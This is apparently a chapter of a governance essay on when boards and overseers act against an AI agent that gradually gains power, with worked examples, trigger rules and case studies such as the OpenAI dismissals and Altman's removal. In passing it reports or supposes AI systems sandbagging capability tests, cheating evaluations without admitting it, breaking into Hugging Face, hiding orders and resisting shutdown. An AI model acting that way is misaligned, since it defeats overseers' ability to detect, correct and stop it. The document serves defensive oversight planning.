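This is some of the better evidence that real groups act late, because the comparison already accounts for the value of learning more before deciding. But that conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. If boards know, for instance, that good replacements are scarcer than Taylor assumes, their reluctance is more reasonable than it looks.

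The same reluctance can raise the threshold for acting on an AI agent. Suppose the directors chose the agent and would lose face by cancelling it, whether or not it was dangerous. If K is that personal loss, they will act only if p is above (C + K)/(C + sL). With C at 20, L at 100, s at 0.9 and K at 10, the threshold rises from 18% to 27%, although the danger is the same.

Directors can test themselves by asking whether they would buy the agent today, on its current terms. If they would not, and the difficulty of switching doesn't explain why they keep it, they are probably protecting an earlier decision.

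### Do people usually act too late?

Each cause described so far can make a group act late, but this doesn't establish that groups act late on average. In experiments, individuals act too early as well as too late.

Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport (1997) found that participants tended to stop too early in a task known as the secretary problem. In this task, people see applicants one at a time in random order and must make a final decision to accept or reject each one before seeing the next. They win only if they choose the best of all the applicants. The optimal strategy is to reject roughly the first 37%, or about 30 out of 80, and then take the first applicant who is better than all of them.

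If the manufacturer's directors are impatient and stop early, they might cancel the agent after one odd order. They might equally end the investigation after one good explanation and never act.

In a study by Cade Massey and George Wu (2005), participants watched a series of signals and judged whether the process producing them had changed, which is closer to the overseers' task. They paid too much attention to the signals and too little to how reliable the signals were and how often the process changed. As a result, they overreacted when changes were rare and signals were noisy, and underreacted when changes were common and signals were precise.

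Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of having turned dangerous, and a warning is 1.5 times as likely from a dangerous agent as from a harmless one. The warning should raise the probability only to 1.5%. If the chance starts at 20% and the warning is nine times as likely from a dangerous agent, the probability should rise to 69%. Someone who answers "about 30%" in both cases greatly overestimates the danger in the first and greatly underestimates it in the second.

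It is hard to tell which error to expect with AI. Suppliers update their systems often, which should make people underreact, but most warning signs are noisy, which should make them overreact. Overseers who build a more reliable monitor should be prepared to react more strongly than feels natural.

People seem to hold on to failing projects for too long. Sandri, Schade, Musshoff and Odening (2010), in *Holding On for Too Long?*, had entrepreneurs and other participants decide when to give up a project with uncertain returns. Many kept it past the optimal point to sell, even after allowing for the value of waiting. An AI agent that has served well but is slowly becoming a liability is a similar case.

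Groups can also be hasty. In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (2021), Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues had individuals and groups buy information before making a decision. Participants generally behaved much as the theory predicts, but groups deciding by majority rule were especially quick and inaccurate. When participants could gather information step by step, they also settled for less accuracy the longer it took. In the Abbink experiment, many players also fought when they would have done better to accept an offer.

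Outside the laboratory, people can be too alarmed about the process that Somer and McCoy describe. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (Treisman, 2024) discusses findings by Andrew Little and Anne Meng that incumbents around the world still lose elections about as often as they used to. To explain why people might worry too much about democracy, Treisman suggests that vivid disasters are easy to imagine, that bad news gets more attention than good news, and that people confuse how often a sign precedes a disaster with how often a disaster follows the sign. For example, many throat-cancer patients have a cough, but most people with a persistent cough do not have throat cancer.

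Treisman offers these as plausible hypotheses, without direct evidence that they cause the alarm. In one memorable false alarm, the French writer Jean-François Revel warned in 1984 that democracy might soon disappear from the West. Over the next ten years the number of democracies rose by 35. But an alarm can look false because people acted on it. Treisman accepts this possibility, though some research on climate messages suggests that frightening people often makes them give up instead.

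Dictators' allies are not simply slow to act either, since half of the dictators in Svolik's data lost power within 3.5 years. "Systematically late" is therefore too strong. The evidence that groups act late is best where the present arrangement continues without anyone deciding to keep it and the people in charge have something to lose by changing it, as with chief executives and failing projects. Most companies that already depend on an AI agent are in that position.

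### Bystanders on camera

Evidence from security cameras challenges psychologists' long-held belief that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined recordings of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa and found that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no bystander effect in violent or dangerous emergencies. The presence of others can even make people more likely to help.

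A group can act even if most of its members do nothing. If twelve people are watching and each has an 18% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so about nine times out of ten. Those who step in may still fail, as when bystanders tried to help George Floyd but could not save him.

In the escalator death near Boston, by contrast, no passenger pressed the stop button. More than a dozen people passed the man, Steven McCluskey, and only two briefly tried to help, Infobae reported in *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Perez notes that the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes.

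One death is weaker evidence than hundreds of recorded conflicts, and newspapers covered it partly because it was so unusual. But the circumstances may help explain it. A fight is loud and plainly an emergency, while a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn could seem drunk or asleep. People watching a fight see how the others react and can step in together. Passengers going by at intervals each see only a few seconds of the event and may assume that the staff already know.

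When an agent gains power gradually, its overseers see ambiguous signs, often at different times and in different departments. A manager who joined last month doesn't know how much more the agent does now than it did a year ago.

### The AI companies' statement

AI companies face a harder version of the volunteer's dilemma, because one manager's report is enough to alert the board, but one company that slows down does not stop the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all cooperate, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. If one company pauses and its rivals continue, it loses customers and the danger barely falls.

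On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about this problem. It warns that AI capabilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and notes that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

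Headlines made this sound more drastic than it was. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, describes the signatories as urging the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stays closer to the text, reporting that they wanted help building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Asking for those means makes sense on much weaker evidence than asking for a slowdown, because having them does little harm if nobody uses them.

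The statement may also have reduced the silence that makes people wait for one another. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Employees who had worried privately could now see that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic had signed too.

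The signatures are harder to interpret because such senior people signed. Signing was probably safe for most employees, and a few may have signed to please their superiors. The list had 1,171 names in an early version and nearly 1,400 by the autumn. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, who signed, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading laboratories, in a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The rest may disagree, may not have been following the issue, or may be keeping quiet.

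The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that people needed an incident before they would act. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own training and that companies might have to pace development. Gold reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment. Perez recounts that in September Amodei proposed that the companies coordinate on checkpoints for new capabilities and let outside evaluators work inside them. The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea the same day. Anthropic's training delay in November showed that a company acting alone could slow one project, at least briefly.

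### The dismissals at OpenAI

Wang soon had a different experience of speaking up, when OpenAI dismissed her and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

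The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal. On 1 September a news site published details of how OpenAI's Astra model worked, and the company began looking for the source. Investigators suspected three OpenAI researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

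OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would bring in more outside safety assessors. OpenAI told the Journal that the use of Signal was unapproved but not the only reason it parted ways with the researchers.

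The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally, without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

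Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. All three had recently criticised the pace or safety of AI development in public, so they have reason to be suspicious. But a company has to protect its secrets and may have good reasons not to publish the findings of a personnel investigation.

The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did wrong, so a colleague who wants to warn an outside auditor has to guess which messages are safe. This raises c in Diekmann's model, and if c rises from a fifth of b to half of b in a group of ten, the chance that nobody speaks rises from 17% to 46%. Korbak asks for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help honest employees whether or not the company was right about these three.

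The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but so far that has not happened. OpenAI later said that researchers from METR and Redwood Research had worked inside the company in a pilot to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. thezvi observes that people still at OpenAI have not commented on the dismissals. Their silence doesn't show whether they are frightened, agree with the company, or are just following its advice not to discuss personnel matters.

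## Fixing triggers and authority in advance

Overseers can avoid much of this hesitation by deciding how they will respond to the agent's actions before they depend on it. A *trigger* is an observation that they agree in advance to answer with a specified response. For example, the manufacturer's directors could agree to freeze the agent's permissions if it places an order beyond its authority.

A director who would lose face by cancelling the agent wanted a suspicion of 27% before doing so, when 18% would have been enough. If the directors set the threshold before they buy the agent, they have no earlier choice to defend and so no reason to ask for more than 18%.

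A rule also means nobody has to be the first to speak up. In the example of ten managers, nobody reported the agent in 46% of cases. If reporting becomes a routine duty, and a manager who reports loses only a twentieth of what they gain from the report, the chance that nobody reports is below 4% by Diekmann's formula.

Finally, a rule makes inaction visible. Without one, if the board ignores a gap in the logs, the minutes show nothing, because nobody proposed anything. With a rule, the minutes would show that a response was due on, say, 4 May and did not happen.

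### The parts of a usable rule

A promise to "intervene if the agent becomes too powerful" leaves nearly everything undecided. The trigger should be an observation that a company's finance chief and purchasing manager would both recognise even if they disagree about whether the agent is deceptive, such as a $12,000 payment to a supplier when the agent's limit was $10,000.

Somebody has to judge whether the trigger has occurred. That person needs a deputy and should have no stake in the answer. They should decide only whether the event fits the trigger's description, because asking whether the agent is dangerous would reopen the argument that the rule was meant to settle.

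The rule should also specify a response, who will carry it out, a deadline, and a condition for lifting the response. People are most likely to forget to specify what happens if nobody decides, even though groups often act late because they never hold a vote.

Perez asks similar questions about any stop: what people can physically interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. In the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic could cut off access, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about the other three questions. At the manufacturer, a junior engineer may be the one who sees the agent create a new password, so the rule should let any employee report what they see directly to the judge.

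### What to watch

The directors can base a trigger on what the agent can do, how it behaves, or how much the company depends on it.

A capability trigger can give the earliest warning, because a supplier can test a new version before anyone uses it. But a capable agent then has a reason to underperform on the tests, and tests also stop separating stronger models from weaker ones as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research.

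Behaviour is closer to what the directors are worried about, though a patient agent may do nothing suspicious until it is too late.

Dependence is the hardest for the agent to fake, because the team measures it by watching employees. The manufacturer's shutdown margin is 12 weeks in April and falls by 1.5 weeks a month. If a decision takes six months to take effect, the margin shrinks by 9 weeks, so a trigger set below 9 weeks would come too late. If the margin began to fall twice as fast, the trigger would have to be at 18 weeks. If the decision took effect in two months, a trigger at 3 weeks would be enough at the present rate, and one at 6 weeks at the faster rate.

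The sensible response to a small margin is to restore it by training buyers or taking back some of the work. A small margin doesn't make the agent any more likely to be dangerous, so it would be odd to cancel a harmless agent because of it.

### One signature or three

The directors should make it easy to freeze the agent and harder to cancel it. Suppose each of five directors would mistakenly want to act against a harmless agent in 5% of quarters and would recognise a dangerous one 60% of the time.

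| Rule | Acts against a harmless agent | Acts against a dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one director can act | 23% | 99% |
| Three directors must agree | 0.1% | 68% |

An unnecessary freeze lasting a quarter loses the company 1. If any one director can impose a freeze, the expected loss while the agent is harmless is 0.23 a quarter. Cancelling a harmless agent loses 20, so if any one director could cancel it, the expected loss would be 4.5. Requiring three votes reduces that to about 0.02, but the board then misses a dangerous agent almost a third of the time. That is easier to accept if a director has already frozen the agent, because the board can vote again next month with nearly the same chance of success.

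These figures hold only if the directors make their mistakes independently. In practice the directors read the same reports, so a one-signature rule would add less protection than calculated, and a three-signature rule would prevent fewer errors.

### Permissions that lapse

Suppose the directors vote on whether the agent may keep paying suppliers, and any decision needs three votes. Two are in favour, one is against, and two are unsure and abstain. The agent keeps the permission if it is permanent, but loses it if it was set to expire on 30 June unless renewed. With an expiry date, the people who want the agent to keep its power have to make the case for it.

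Writing about AI agents in general, Perez argues that regulators should rely partly on permissions that limit in advance what an agent can do, because nobody can guarantee that a capable agent will let itself be stopped.

An expiry date in a policy document has little effect unless the agent's password stops working on that date and the agent doesn't manage the system that issues passwords. The agent's access also shouldn't end too abruptly. According to Perez, suddenly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. If the agent's payment permission lapses during the month-end run, the agent might still prepare each payment for an employee to approve.

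The greater risk is that renewal becomes a formality. A manager with forty permissions to renew every quarter will probably sign them all in one afternoon. The company could spread the renewal dates over the quarter and require one fact with each renewal, such as when an employee last did the task by hand. If nobody has done it for a year, the manager would have to explain why the agent should keep the permission.

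### A rule for the manufacturer

The directors might adopt the following rule before the agent places its first order. The rule assumes the engineers have already cut the lead time for a switch-off to two months.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent places an order, makes a payment or creates a password beyond its written authority, or its logs have a gap of more than an hour that nobody explains within two working days. One finding is enough if the shutdown margin is 12 weeks or less. Otherwise it takes two within six months. |
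| Judge | The head of internal audit, or a named deputy, decides whether a finding fits this description. Any employee may report one. |
| First response | The judge or any one director freezes new permissions and has a person approve every payment. Either of two named engineers carries this out within 24 hours. |
| Deadline | The review team reports within 14 days. Within 21 days the directors vote on whether to withdraw the agent, which takes three of five votes. |
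| Lifting | The freeze ends once the team has found the cause in records that the agent cannot edit and the engineers have fixed it. Three directors may also lift it for 30 days at a time, giving written reasons. |
| If nobody decides | From day 22, employees take back one product line a week until the directors vote. |

The last part gives directors who like the agent a reason to call the meeting themselves, because each week of delay takes work away from the agent. Otherwise, they might prefer never to vote.

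In the first quarter the margin is still above 12 weeks, so the order to the unapproved vendor is only recorded. If the log gap is discovered in May, that one finding is enough to trigger the freeze within a day. The directors' suspicion is then about 4%, so they would probably vote to keep the agent. But the freeze stays in place until somebody explains the gap, and acting against the agent later should be nearly as likely to work as it was in May.

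### Who stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that people seldom have this kind of authority ready when they need it. The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop the coding scheme, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the rest independently. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

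Of the 1,213 that remained, 972 had no stop. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for instance, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop.

In the 241 incidents where a system was stopped, a technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34.

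Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 of them, somebody had the means and the authority but didn't use them. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases, and technology in the remaining 126.

| Type of harm or system | Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
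| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| Non-agentic system | 538 | 87% | 13% |
| System assisting a human decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
| Agentic system | 35 | 14% | 86% |

The last row is closest to the manufacturer's situation. It suggests that a written rule is not enough without a tested way to cut the agent off, but it covers only 35 incidents. In the 30 where technology was missing, most of the systems were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents.

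The split between authority and technology also depends heavily on one coding decision. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and found that five needed correcting. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, so the study provides little evidence about how to stop one that does.

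Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven impose a binding duty to stop: the EU AI Act, a California law, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of these apply to a system that is already running. The EU requires a stop button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to use it. In Korea, the head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated organisation supports it.

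Vietnam's law allocates responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order them to. But an agent that gains leverage gradually may not cause a serious incident until it is too late to stop the agent. Perez's list is probably incomplete, and it leaves out laws on particular products, such as vehicle codes. Even so, the manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the law when it can write its own rule.

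### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a trigger for gradual change. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" that capabilities will improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further if it continues.

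Counting expected progress matters because benchmark scores lag behind the pace of research. The manufacturer has the same reason to act on the shutdown margin it expects to have in two months.

In a share filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it wrote in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

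METR found the argument in Anthropic's February report inadequate and also disagreed with parts of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the August report that the acceleration was below a factor of two, but according to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. After METR's November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

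Estimates of progress are so uncertain that the difference between a 1.97-fold and a twofold increase means very little. It seems better to set the trigger at a probability, such as a one-in-three chance that progress has doubled. Otherwise the people who judge whether it has been met can wait for precision that the data will never have.

The threshold is tied to plans for safeguards rather than to a halt. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the security and monitoring measures as steps Anthropic meant to take by the time it reached the threshold. According to the 10 November filing, the company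 was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

Twenty days later, Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches points out that the delay was already in the October filing, before Anthropic had decided that the threshold was met, which suggests that the delay was not a response to the threshold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reason Amodei gave, which was that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next models. Amodei also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

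Outsiders can't check the judgement behind the trigger. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, and doesn't say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The manufacturer can avoid this weakness by having someone other than the agent's users judge each finding.

### Thresholds that move and measures that fail

People can also rewrite a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors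 are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches accepts this reasoning and finds it more worrying than bad faith, because a sound argument was enough to remove the promise.

The manufacturer's rule should be somewhat easier to keep, because stopping a dangerous agent protects the company itself, whatever its competitors do. The directors could also agree that changes that loosen the rule take effect only after 90 days, while changes that tighten it apply at once. This would let them correct a bad rule but not drop it in the week it first applied to them.

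Measures can be gamed too. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. As Perez observes, the cheating in that case was done by people, but an AI system may itself cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat on evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. The manufacturer's agent, or a manager in a hurry, could stay under a $10,000 limit by splitting a $12,000 order in two. The team can make this harder by adding up each supplier's orders over a month and choosing some of its spot checks at random.

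A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers had a gap for eleven months. The manufacturer could test its own rule by planting an unauthorised order twice a year and measuring how long the freeze takes.

A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong for a particular case, as with the freeze in May. If that freeze lasted the whole quarter, it would keep the chance of success at 95% instead of letting it fall to 85%. At a suspicion of 4%, the expected benefit is 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.96, so the company would do slightly better without the freeze. But the net expected loss from freezing a quarter too early is only 0.56, which seems acceptable in exchange for not having to argue about the decision. If the net loss were larger, three directors could lift the freeze and put their reasons in writing.

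### Planning for a warning event

Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that it is a poor plan to expect an alarming incident to force everyone to act, instead of writing rules, as many people do. If safeguards block most small misuse, the first visible harm may come from a determined group and be very large. Near misses rarely make headlines. A cyberattack carried out with AI can look like the work of a skilled human team, so people may not learn that AI was involved until interest has faded.

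Even an event that everyone notices can lead to the wrong response. German rhetoric and land grabs in the 1930s alarmed the French, who stepped up work on the Maginot Line, fortifications designed to repel infantry assaults like those of the First World War. In 1940 German motorised forces went around it through the Ardennes. Leicht expects the first big AI event to matter most, because people will take positions and pass laws that later events won't easily change.

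The Hugging Face intrusion only partly supports this, since people soon knew that AI was responsible and some of them acted on that knowledge. But the case was unusually easy because the developer could recognise its own test.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, brought down about a tenth of the early internet within a day. Better monitoring would have helped, but nobody was watching for such an event, and the first computer emergency response team was set up only afterwards. The second kind of failure occurred in 2018, when a Chinese scientist created gene-edited babies even though scientists had agreed well beforehand that nobody should do so yet. Their agreement needed to be backed by an enforceable rule, but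 China made the practice a crime only later.

The manufacturer's directors can prepare by writing down what a few plausible events would mean. If a fraudster tricks the agent into paying a false invoice, this shows that its payment checks are weak but reveals little about whether it seeks power, so the directors should fix the checks and keep the agent. If another company catches a copy of the same model hiding orders from managers, the directors should treat this as evidence about their own agent, even if its record is clean, and freeze its permissions that day.

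## Carrying out the move and judging its timing

Suppose three of the manufacturer's directors vote to withdraw the agent. The vote gives them the authority, but the move can still fail in the following week. The finance chief may reconnect the agent to get the wages paid, or a director may switch sides after the first angry call from a customer.

### Checks before a decisive move

The directors should first count the people whose help they need after the vote. Say there are six, including two engineers, the finance chief and a contact at the cloud company. If each has a 90% chance of doing their part, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is 53%. With an equally reliable deputy for each, the chance that every part gets done rises to 94%. A manager who has complained about the agent for months may still refuse to say so in public, so the directors should ask each person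 what they will do and say on the day.

Substitutes have to be doing the agent's work before it is switched off. If the buyers are only on call, the first late delivery gives everyone a reason to bring the agent back.

The directors also need reasons that outsiders can check. Somer and McCoy note that people who defend a democracy against its government are often also competing for power, so citizens may attribute an early warning to self-interest. At the manufacturer, people will remember that the agent replaced the purchasing manager's team. The directors could list the unapproved order, the log gap and the late supplier file on one page, with dates and records, and show it to someone who likes the agent. If that person can't see why the directors are worried, a customer probably can't either.

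The first attempt may fail. If revoking the agent's credentials has a 60% chance of working, and the cloud company has a 50% chance of cutting off its chips if that fails, the two steps together have an 80% chance of working. This assumes the agent can't use the first attempt to prepare for the second, so the directors should arrange both before they start.

They should plan all of this without the agent, which may be able to read the company's email. A dangerous agent would also have a reason to exaggerate how long replacing it would take, and they couldn't easily tell its answer from an honest one. They can meet in person, use phones outside the company's systems, and get time estimates from the people who would do the work.

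### Surprise and openness

Acting without notice makes it harder for the agent to respond, but leaves no time to win over the people whose cooperation the directors need. Suppose the agent then manages to respond only 5% of the time, but those people go along only half the time. The move works in 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%, of cases. Suppose that after two weeks of open discussion, people go along 90% of the time. If the agent can use those two weeks to protect itself in 40% of cases, the move works 54% of the time, slightly more often than without notice. The success rate is 18% if the agent can protect itself in 80% of cases, and 81% if it can do so in only 10%.

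The choice depends mainly on what the agent could do with a warning. A dictator who is warned can arrest the plotters, but a purchasing agent that can't create passwords or read the directors' messages can do much less. Freezing its permissions before the discussion starts would limit it further.

The directors can also tell employees the rule in advance without telling them when a switch-off will happen. If employees have known for a year that an unexplained log gap leads to a freeze and a vote, they have had time to object to the rule, and only the timing of the switch-off will surprise them.

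Secrecy can also lead the directors to act on evidence that nobody has checked. Any witness they question might leak the plan, so they are tempted not to question anyone.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors chose secrecy in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss him. Much of what people now know about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and Altman.

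The directors had been losing trust in Altman for at least a year. One of them, Helen Toner, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) contains extracts from the directors' depositions. In April 2023, Altman proposed that the director Adam D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner thought this was an excuse, because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. The directors also discovered that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Another director, Tasha McCauley, confirmed six issues behind the dismissal, including incorrect statements about which products had passed a safety review and a claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.

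Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. He then took his concerns to Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley, who asked for supporting material, and he sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

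Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One passage, about Altman's departure from an earlier job, relied on Murati's account of what another executive had told her. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the people named in the memo. When asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

On 16 November the four directors signed Altman's dismissal and named Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They announced it on 17 November, writing that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he quit the company. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He testified that he could not get clear answers from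 the directors about their reasons (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

That weekend, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He also says that the directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, and that he opposed the idea but the others were more open to it. The Piedmont Exedra reported McCauley's testimony that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying there had been "an evil coup".

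On Sunday, 19 November, the board repeated that its decision was final and chose an outsider, Emmett Shear, to replace Murati. According to Toner, Murati had not wanted the interim post unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and never told her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and didn't realize that the outcome depended on her.

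By Monday, Murati was helping to organise Altman's return. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned.

The directors could take away Altman's title, but the employees could withhold the work that made the company valuable. Microsoft made their threat to do so believable by offering to hire all of them. The offer was serious, since an OpenAI executive estimated that paying the employees for their shares would cost at least $25 billion. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella and his colleagues also discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two, although Nadella described this as making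 suggestions.

Altman denied the central charge in May 2026, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal. Four former colleagues had testified that he lied to or misled them, and he said under cross-examination that he disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reported. During the weekend itself, he texted Murati that he was still willing to walk away if that would help.

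The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. This finding is consistent with McCauley's list if the directors worried less about the products than about whether Altman told them the truth about safety reviews.

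OpenAI never published the full report. A two-member committee oversaw it. One member was Bret Taylor, whom Altman had earlier proposed as a director, and McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question the committee's independence, though he still had shares in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

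The timing is the easiest part to defend. Sutskever had waited for a majority, and Altman had already tried to remove one of its members from the board, so the directors could reasonably fear that they would soon lose the votes.

The board's evidence was enough to explain why its members had lost trust. McCauley, for example, knew first-hand what she had said about Toner. But they could not easily use a file of unchecked screenshots to persuade an investor or several hundred employees. Sutskever now says that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also calls the process rushed and blames this on the board's inexperience.

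The preparation was much worse. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors chose Murati as interim chief executive, but she was not committed to the decision, and they had no agreed successor when she changed sides. They could have fixed some of this without risking a leak. Murati already knew what was in the memo, so they could have asked whether she would defend the dismissal to her staff. They could also have written a fuller explanation before announcing the dismissal. Finding a permanent successor would have meant telling only one or two more people.

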